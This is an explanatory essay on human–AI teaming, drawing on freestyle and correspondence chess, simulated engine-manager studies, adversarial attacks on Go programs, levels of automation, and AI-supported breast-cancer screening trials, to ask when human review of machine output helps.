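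The evidence about strong computers is also weaker than the slogan suggests. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that one Hydra machine, with 16 processors, played the main tournament without any human involvement and came 24th with 3.5 points. Another, with 32 processors and a human who intervened, came 16th with 4 points. The second machine ran a version that had been installed two days before the event and not fully tested. A half-point difference over eight games could easily be luck, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of what the human added.

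Strong players with engines also did well in 2005, since the other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters. One unusually good amateur team beat them, but that is not enough to conclude that amateurs with a good method generally have an advantage.

### Who won the eight tournaments

Each later event had a main tournament, and most had a separate final for the eight or ten best entrants. The main tournaments do not support the common claim that these events proved a centaur always beat an engine alone, though the list of champions gives it some support.

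| Event | Champion | Leader of the main tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2005 | ZackS, two amateurs | ZackS |
| 2, March–April 2006 | Zor_champ, a team running Hydra | Vvarkey, unaided engine |
| 3, June–July 2006 | Rajlich, a team with a grandmaster and two international masters | Rajlich, tied with Intagrand, an engine player |
| 4, autumn 2006 | Xakru, two experienced correspondence players | Nebula, unaided engine |
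| 5, March 2007 | Flying Saucers, one club player | A 17-way tie |
| 6, June 2007 | Rajlich, two international masters | Mission Control, unaided engine |
| 7, September 2007 | Anson Williams's team | Planned without a separate final |
| 8, April 2008 | Ultima, thought to be a correspondence master | Moro Gamgee, said to be a team of two |

The second event is the least certain case. In ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the series and reported on it, classes Zor_champ as a centaur. He presents this partly as an assumption, because players used nicknames and often kept their methods secret. In the main tournament, Vvarkey's operator let the engine Rybka play without intervening and scored 7.5 out of 8.

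Engines probably did so well in 2006 because the games were faster. Each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, or 50 seconds a move in a 60-move game. For the third event, the organisers returned to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, or 75 seconds a move over the same length, expressly to relieve the time pressure on centaurs. The later centaur victories came under these rules, which were chosen to give people more time to contribute.

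Even with the extra time, people had no clear advantage in the main tournaments. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants in the sixth event let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten finalists were engine-only players, as expected if human involvement made no difference. None of the grandmasters qualified. The fourth event had looked better for people, since only two of its ten finalists were engine-only players. Dagh Nielsen, one of the finalists, estimated that engines made up 30 to 50 per cent of that main tournament. If every entrant had had the same chance of qualifying, the probability of two or fewer engines reaching the final would have been 38 per cent at the lower estimate and 5 per cent at the higher one.

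Finals suited centaurs better than the main tournaments did, because the finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare openings against a particular engine. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, had led the sixth main tournament but finished sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how it lost its first game there. Its opponents, a centaur team called Flyingfatman, steered it out of its stored openings into a sharp position, where it kept playing quickly. At move 24 they made a quiet bishop move that worked only because they could give up a rook for a knight six moves later, which was further ahead than the engine's search reached. Mission Control resigned shortly after its search found the sacrifice.

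This is a clear example of people exploiting an engine's known weakness, but the rest of the final was less one-sided. The Rajlich team won with 6 points out of 9, and three others scored 5.5. One of the three, an international master playing as Klosterfrau, played as a centaur in only two of his nine games. Most of his score came from an engine with a good set of stored openings.

The fourth final was just as close. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, describes the result as a "clear, but lucky dominance" of skilful centaurs. The unaided engine Nebula lost its last game but would have tied for first with a win. In the finals from the third event to the sixth, 60 to 75 per cent of the games were draws, so one or two results could decide a title.

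### What the successful teams had in common

Winners did not need to be strong chess players. Nielsen, who won the fifth event alone as Flying Saucers, had an international rating of 2163, the level of a good club player. Williams, who led the winning team in the seventh, was a telecommunications engineer with no rating. Their results, together with ZackS's, make Kasparov's point about weak players more convincing than the first tournament alone could.

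However, their methods differed. ZackS and Xakru each compared several engines. Xakru's two members used up to four computers and talked over the internet from cities 250 kilometres apart. One of them habitually opposed the engines' suggestions and created as much confusion on the board as he could. Nielsen ran only Rybka. He explains in Nickel (2007), *Freestyle Chess*, that an engine's output needs interpreting. A player who knows which lines the engine neglects and which positions it misjudges may therefore gain little from a second engine.

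He ran two copies of Rybka side by side. The faster computer searched for the single best move, so he could spot distant dangers early. The slower one listed the best two, three or four moves, so he could see whether he had only one good choice or several worth checking. This showed him where his own judgment might be useful.

Adding more people and machines could also hurt a team's play. A Czech team entered the second event with four players and six computers, and Nickel was not surprised that such complicated coordination kept it in constant danger of running out of time. Some teams lost good positions because of the interface. In the third final, a player named Campolungo released the mouse on the wrong square and turned an equal position into a lost one, then did it again three rounds later. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, concludes that human ideas,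 not hardware, decided the important games, but he also attributes many mistakes to people.

The champions' most consistent advantage was knowing from experience where engines go wrong. This helped ZackS return to the top, but they did not stay there. They shared third place in the fourth event under another name, then came seventh in the fifth final and 54th of 112 in the sixth main tournament. Cramton qualified for the eighth final under a new name. In Nickel's freestyle rating list of July 2007, ZackS ranked 33rd with 2616 points from 65 games. Vvarkey ranked first with 2754 points but had played only 15 games, and Nickel considered a rating settled only after 30. Among entrants with at least 30 games, the Rajlich team ranked first and ZackS twelfth.

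### How good the moves were

Tournament results depend on the opponents and on a few decisive games, so judging the moves themselves also helps. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and from competitions between engines. Each data point was one entrant's performance over at least 100 moves.

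He used three measures:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the move played than its own choice
- the same error scaled to the position, because players lose more by this count when one side is already ahead

Regan left out positions in which one side led by the equivalent of more than three pawns, to keep them from distorting the results.

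For 2005 to 2008, he compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines in engine-only events. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have taken about half of the top places. On matching moves, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two measures of error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

These results are compatible, because a match with Stockfish's move counts the same whether the alternative was nearly as good or a blunder. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each of the others, while another matches on 60 and loses an average of 0.0875. Both lose 3.5 pawns in total. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of good play than low error is. Teams that compared several engines may also have tended to choose moves that most engines, including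 later ones, rate highly.

The comparison was not quite fair to the freestyle entrants. Regan traces their weaker showing on error to one set of engine matches, run by a group called CEGT. The engines in these matches also did better on error than those in the other engine events, and they had 120 minutes for their first 40 moves, far more than most freestyle players had. When Regan added engine performances from the following five years, freestyle entrants kept their lead in matching moves and came closer to their proportionate share of the top places on error, even though he thought the newer engines biased the comparison against them.

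Stockfish's analysis was limited because it spent less than 20 seconds on most moves, which was less time than the players had taken. Regan argues that it can still measure the overall quality of play, just as a net can be used to compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most slip through. He chose Stockfish over Rybka 3, which he had used in his earlier study, because many freestyle teams had consulted earlier versions of Rybka. Using Rybka 3 again could have made their moves look better than they were.

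A more serious problem is that not all freestyle entrants were centaurs. Some let an engine play alone, and they made up about half the field in the sixth event. Regan included the entire PAL/CSS series and describes no step for removing these entrants. His figures therefore compare two kinds of competition and cannot isolate how much the people in freestyle events improved on their engines.

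## What people add when the machine is far stronger

Freestyle chess continued after the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, and engines kept getting stronger. In 2017 an engine called Zor reportedly won the Ultimate Challenge, an online freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prize money, and the best centaur came third. A single tournament is weak evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen went further in a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, writing that engines had for years been too strong for human-engine teams to make sense.

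Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute than a fast online game. Players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In the 32nd world championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, each player had 50 days for every ten moves, so a shortage of time would not explain a small human contribution.

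### Finals with hardly any wins

Correspondence chess champions used to win most of their games. Vladimir Zagorovsky won seven out of 12 in the 1960s (ICCF, *WC04/final, World Championship 04 Final*). The champion won six out of 16 in the 24th final (ICCF, *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*) and three in the 29th (ICCF, *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*). Jon Edwards took the 32nd title on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws.

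CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, has counted the results of each final:

| World championship final | Games | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

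The lower share of draws in the 32nd final is due to one player, who lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on the Chess.com forum. Without his games, 116 of 120 (97 per cent) were draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share at around 98 per cent in many current tournaments.

Some of the remaining wins have nothing to do with the moves. The opening post of the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) counted 55 draws by late November 2023. A month later there were nine wins, apparently because a finalist had died and his opponents received the points. ICCF's results show a similar pattern in the final of its 23rd World Cup, a separate competition whose 78 games had all finished by July 2026. The player in last place lost six of his 12 games by exceeding the time limit.

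So many draws make it hard to measure what people contribute. If 98 per cent of games are drawn and the results are independent, a player in a 17-player final has a 72 per cent chance of drawing all 16 games, and about 12 of the 17 will do so. People may be adding nothing to their engines, or they may be finding slightly better moves without winning more games. If chess is a draw with good play, as most strong players assume, better moves win only when the opponent makes a serious mistake. The finals also include no score for an engine playing alone, so they cannot show synergy.

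A finer scoring scale might reveal small differences. In November 2025 Nickel started a 78-game tournament to try a system by Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side finishes with more material scores 3–1, and a draw with equal material scores 2–2. One reader objected that the side with less material is sometimes closer to winning. If so, the new scores would measure something other than good play.

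### What the champion thought he added

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards credits "considerable fortune" for his title and does not claim to have outplayed the engines. He says one of his two wins came from a clerical error, presumably his opponent's. On the forum thread about the next final, contributor Uri Blass said he would not be surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying an engine's move, which would be an unintended wrong override.

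Edwards makes a stronger case for his earlier games. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, engines favoured castling at move 21 because it would leave White a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a certain draw, since Black could block White's progress. Edwards had studied the position before the game and moved a rook instead, which led to an endgame he could win. In 2017, against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, he played a bishop move that seems to lose a piece if an engine searches only a few moves ahead, but works because of a bishop sacrifice four moves later. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". He had directed the engine to a line it would otherwise have discarded.

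Newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, left less room for this. In the 32nd final, Edwards tried to beat Sergey Osipov with a long plan to force Black to advance a pawn on the queen's side. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so each step had to work within that limit. The pawn advanced one square after 38 moves. Edwards believed he could force it forward again, but not within 50 moves, so he gave up the plan, and the game was drawn at move 119. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes his claim that no computer would consider or find the 38-move sequence. Even if he is right, the sequence led only to a draw, so it is not evidence that he improved on the engine.

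Edwards's practical advice in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) is more modest. When an engine rates several moves almost equally, he thinks a player would be "daft" to take the top one automatically. He recommends studying grandmaster games with the same pawn structure and following a plan. If the moves really are equally good, choosing the second or third doesn't weaken the player's position, and a coherent plan may set the opponent more problems. This doesn't raise the correction rate, however, because the engine's top move wasn't an error.

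### Choosing and preparing the engine

Some researchers think people still contribute to chess played with engines, but at a different stage. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Traditional chess skill lost its value once players had engines, but players still differed in how well they worked with them. On this view, people contribute by choosing and configuring engines and preparing openings.

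This complicates the interpretation of the 2017 tournament. Even an engine that plays every move by itself has an operator who selected the program, the computer and the stored openings. Baum and Laux would call these choices anticipatory supervision. But if this is where people add value, an organisation should spend its money on people who set up and test the system. That value is not a reason to have somebody approve each output.

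Programs can also do part of this work, including the comparison of engines that ZackS did themselves. Cowen describes a system by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and his colleagues. It starts from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, combines up to ten AI players with different strategies, and switches to another player when one makes no progress. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

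Research since then has not settled how much the human operator adds. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers concentrate on how players assess positions and select moves, with less attention to collaboration between people and AI. They also warn against mistaking augmentation for synergy, and point out that hybrid systems differ in where and when they combine their members' abilities. Preparing an engine the night before is a different job from overruling it during a game, so evidence about one reveals little about the other. The mapping depends on Ciancarini and Pareschi's judgment, because no second person independently classified all the studies.

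### Knowing whose move to trust

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) separated two jobs that the human in a centaur does at once: forming an opinion about the best move, and deciding whether to play that move or the machine's. They simulated the first job with Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case strong amateurs rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Both programs chose moves without searching ahead.

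When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two. The team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, starting from 500 positions with each colour. The score is

score = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

In the first experiment Shoresh and Loewenstein used a weak version of Leela, so that the partners were nearly equal.

| Player or manager | Score |
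|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with a strong engine as manager | 0.4775 to 0.501 |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 0.5435 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.799 |

A manager that chose at random scored between the two partners, so mixing them did not produce synergy by itself. Using the strong engine as manager did produce synergy, but making the engine stronger hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein let it search one, three, five or fifteen moves deep, counting each side's move separately. At fifteen moves, the engine would have scored 0.942 playing the opponent itself, but the team it managed scored no higher than 0.501 at any depth.

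They attribute this to the engine rating each move as if it would play the rest of the game. Suppose one move wins by force but needs ten exact follow-ups, while the other keeps a small, safe advantage. A strong engine rates the forced win higher. But Maia and Leela may go wrong at the third follow-up, in which case the team would have done better with the safe move. An expert who supervises weaker colleagues can make the same mistake by approving a plan that only the expert could carry out.

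The trained manager learned from results instead. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed during training, Shoresh and Loewenstein played the game out twice, once from each suggested move, and used the outcomes to teach the manager which partner's move to choose. The manager received only the position, without the two suggestions, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited each partner. It also learned some chess, since its network gave more weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had given it the rules for how pieces move. The experiment therefore shows only that more knowledge of the subject soon stops helping a manager, not that a manager can do without any.

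The oracle is a benchmark that no real team could use. For each choice, it simulates the rest of the game after both candidate moves separately, with the stronger partner playing on against an exact model of the opponent, and picks the move with the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its 0.799 as a sign of large unused potential, but some of that potential comes from knowing how the game will turn out. If two equally good moves each had an independent 40 per cent chance of winning, someone who could see both outcomes before choosing would win 64 per cent of the time without any insight into chess.

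The next experiments made the partners unequal in three steps, keeping Maia unchanged and strengthening both Leela and the opponent each time. At the smallest gap, the strong engine and the trained manager both improved on Leela alone, and this time the strong engine did better. At the two larger gaps, only the oracle improved on Leela alone. It rarely chose Maia, which suggests that its gain came from a few important moves. A manager that chooses Maia slightly too often loses more on the other moves than it gains on these, as the break-even condition would predict for a very accurate machine.

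No people took part in these experiments. Maia reproduces the moves people tend to make, but it cannot explain a suggestion or detect when a position is beyond its ability. Human reviewers may do better because they can do both. But the manager was trained on how each disputed case would have turned out under either choice, and people almost never get that feedback at work, so they may also do worse.

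### Engines that a weaker partner can follow

A person may also fail to benefit from a good move because they cannot continue from it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how likely a player is to follow an engine's main line. Let Δ be the difference between the engine's ratings of the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and let Δ₀ be the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. Considering only these two moves, the chance of finding the better one is

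*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the best move is ahead by 20 at every step, an expert finds it 88 per cent of the time and a beginner 55 per cent. These chances multiply along the line, so over eight steps, four for each side, the expert finds the best move at every step 36 per cent of the time and the beginner less than 1 per cent.

Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In the model, beginners and intermediate players would struggle with the engine's line in most kinds of position, while experts would struggle mainly when neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn, as in about 64 per cent of positions. He tested no players, and his measure of difficulty depends on the values he chose for Δ₀. But the model shows why an engine's rating of "+0.8" can mislead the person reading it, since that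 is the position's value for someone who will find the moves that follow.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried to build engines that allow for this. They paired each engine with a version of Maia that plays like a weak amateur, in roughly the bottom fifth of players on the chess site Lichess. In one game, a coin toss before every move decided whether the engine or Maia made it, and the two could not consult. In the other, known as hand and brain, the engine named a type of piece and Maia chose the move. The opposing team was Leela and its own copy of Maia.

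The researchers built three kinds of engine. One used Maia's judgments to search ahead, so it explored the moves a weak player would be likely to make. Another checked every possible result of the next coin tosses and picked the move with the best average outcome. The third was a copy of Leela trained further on the team games. All three beat Leela's team in both games. The engine that averaged over coin tosses took about 66 per cent of the points in the coin-toss game, and the one that searched with Maia's judgments took about 60 per cent at hand and brain.

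The engines succeeded by leaving positions in which their partner's likely next move was good enough. None of them was a better chess player than Leela. In ordinary games without partners, the engine built on Maia's judgments scored 0.5 per cent against Leela, and the coin-toss engine scored 14 per cent. Maia did badly when it took the engine's place, so weakness alone did not make a good partner.

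The result matters most for handovers. Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-toss game to a self-driving car that must be ready to return control to the driver at any time. Such a system may have to make a slightly worse choice so that the person can carry on from it, and a buyer who judges systems by how well they perform alone may pick the wrong one. It is uncertain how far the result extends to human partners. The partner in the game was a program whose behavior the designers could model exactly, and part of the advantage came from luring the opposing Maia into mistakes, which has no equivalent when a doctor takes over from a diagnostic program.

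### An amateur who beat the Go programs

A system that almost always beats people can still have a weakness that a person can exploit. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur at the board game Go, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He had no computer help during the games.

A computer had found the method, however. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo by having it practise against a copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though it played Go badly by normal standards. Go players capture a group of enemy stones by enclosing it completely. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly enclosed the ring from outside. KataGo did not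 defend the ring until it was too late. Pelrine studied the method and learned to use it himself. It also worked against other leading programs.

KataGo's average strength had hidden this weakness because ordinary opponents almost never produce the position. Pelrine thought a person would easily have spotted the danger. A human reviewer who knew about the ring could therefore have prevented these defeats despite being far weaker at Go, provided they otherwise left KataGo's moves alone. Watching for the ring is a much narrower job than checking every move, but someone has to find the weakness first.

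The fault was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring. An organisation told that a fault has been fixed should therefore keep looking for variants and keep the reviewers who can recognise it.

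### Teaching people what the machine has learned

Reviewers could also become better judges by learning from the machine. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people had not yet discovered. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from the alternatives it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it differed enough from what occurs in human games.

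Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and solved a new set. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last set than in the first. The sample was small, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with unusual puzzles. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, but a good reviewer needs to know when to disagree. Someone who has learned to think more like AlphaZero might share its blind spots as well as its strengths.

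### Why games are easy to check

Few workplaces have rules as clear as those of chess and Go. A program can reject an illegal move immediately, and a player choosing between two suggestions knows that both are at least allowed. Someone reviewing a contract or a treatment plan may first have to find out which rules apply.

Results are equally clear, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw that both sides accept. Shoresh and Loewenstein could train their manager only because each disputed move led to a number. A meeting summary has no such number, and two competent readers can disagree about whether it is good.

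Players can also try a line and take it back. Edwards could explore an unpromising bishop move for as long as he liked before choosing his move, and a wrong guess wasted only some computing time. A surgeon can't operate one way, see what happens and start again. Where no safe trial is possible, the reviewer has to judge the proposal by reading it, which is closer to what an engine does when it searches only a few moves ahead.

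Chess players can easily get a second opinion by running another engine on the same position. This is most useful when the engines fail in different ways. Wang and colleagues' attack worked on several Go programs developed by separate teams, so agreement among those programs was weaker evidence than it would have been if their weaknesses were unrelated.

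## Dividing the work and keeping the reviewer attentive

Reviewers usually have less freedom than a chess player using an engine, who can consult it, ignore it or start another search at any point. Someone has already decided which cases reach the reviewers, whether they see the machine's answer before forming their own, and when they have to take over. Even with the same person and machine, these decisions affect how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many right answers they change to wrong ones.

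### Which cases go to a person

Some systems decide individual cases with no reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, and no specialist read the images at the point of care. The software detected the damage in 87.2 per cent of those who had it and cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not.

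Between this and a person checking everything, an organisation can send only some cases to a reviewer. The break-even condition applies to a single case as well as to an average. If *q* is the chance that the machine is right in a particular case, review makes a right answer more likely when

*c* / *w* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

A reviewer who catches half of the errors and changes one right answer in twenty to a wrong one has a ratio of 10, so they help only when *q* is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

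Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and its confidence scores divide the cases into 900 easy ones, with 9 errors, and 100 hard ones, with 41 errors. If this reviewer checks every case, they correct 25 errors but introduce about 47, so the team gets about 928 right. If they check only the hard cases, they correct about 20 errors and introduce 3, so the team gets about 967 right while the reviewer checks a tenth as many cases.

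The gain depends on how well the scores separate hard cases from easy ones. Nobody reviews the nine errors that the machine made confidently, and these may be the most harmful. A rule that sent a person only the moves the program was unsure about would probably have missed the trap that let an amateur beat the Go program KataGo.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the scale of automation that includes the approval and veto levels (5 and 6). Its usual form has ten levels.

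| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
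| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The person is in the loop up to level 5 and can at most be on the loop from level 6. From level 8, they may not learn that something needed correcting.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work that the machine takes over. The machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls the stage the type of automation. The gun-detection program at Kenwood High School gathered and analysed video almost entirely by itself, but people decided whether to call the police. A hospital could do the reverse, with a physician making the diagnosis and a program choosing the treatment.

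More automation tends to improve performance while it works and worsen it when it fails. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which was greater at higher levels and later stages, and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with one based on how well people performed. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation (tau of 0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more of it did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments).

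The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that spanned this change, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. People who choose each action themselves may keep track of the situation better than people who only watch. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same laboratory, so the recovery figure is much less reliable than its size suggests.

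It is also uncertain whether the trade-off holds for experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. They also question whether the meta-analysis's rankings can support conclusions about performance. Defenders of the trade-off replied that the simulation and its measures were too limited to refute it. A buyer can reasonably expect more automation to make recovery harder, but should test this with the people who will do the job.

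### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why recovery might suffer. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets the hardest tasks and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work because something unusual has happened, but the operator gets less practice once the machine does the routine work.

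Bainbridge also pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She warned that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that their successors would lack that training.

The software engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) similarly complains that, in computer operations, designers seldom consider whether people can do the tasks left to them well, and assume that these tasks are separate from the automated ones. In practice, people have to keep up with the computer's pace. If an organisation triples the number of cases a machine processes but keeps the same reviewers, it also changes the reviewers' job.

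Handovers are hard for the same reasons. The person watching has to notice the problem, work out what the machine was doing and act, sometimes within seconds. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. A reviewer of loan applications has more time than a driver, but still needs to know what the machine has already done and which facts it has not checked.

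Taylor traces many failures of automation to designers who fix the division of work permanently. Adaptive automation instead shifts tasks between person and machine as the workload or the person's performance changes. This can keep a person in practice during quiet periods, but it also creates more handovers, so there must be a clear rule for whether the person or the machine is in control at any moment.

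### Sorting cases in breast screening

In the Swedish national screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but it never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

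*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

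| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If that reduction came entirely from dropping the second reading, about 88 per cent of examinations had only one reader.

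The final analysis was mainly meant to rule out harm. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support (82 cancers against 93), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial met its target because the whole interval was below a 20 per cent increase, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the interval included no change.

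The evidence for the gain in detection is much stronger, though the benefit to patients is less clear. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, which would make finding them overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

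The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. No group had its images read by the software alone, so the trial does not test for synergy. It does show that a hospital can remove much of the human reading without reducing detection, if it chooses carefully which readings to remove.

### Who judges first

The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's marks. This saves time, but a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

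The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The last column applies the break-even condition, where *c* is the share of mammograms radiologists rated correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong and *w* is the share they rated incorrectly when it was right.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | *c*/*w* |
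|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

The suggestions were right for 70 per cent of the 40 test images, so a reader needed a ratio above 2.3 to do better than the suggestions alone. Only the very experienced group was estimated to exceed that, and narrowly. The estimate assumes that readers were as accurate with right suggestions in the test set as overall. Experience helped, but even these five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misjudged most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

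The experiment does not give a rate for ordinary practice, because clinical software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the ratings. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the fall from about 80 to 20 per cent reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. MASAI, which tested a real system with real patients, measured the net effect and found no overall loss.

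Reviewers can also be misled when the software fails to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the software. The sample was small and contained unusually many errors. But if the effect is real, reviewers working with the software will catch fewer of its misses than their unaided accuracy suggests.

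One remedy is to have the person judge first. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading outperformed conventional reading. The arrangement protects the radiologists' independence, but they still have to read every image, so it doesn't reduce their reading as MASAI did.

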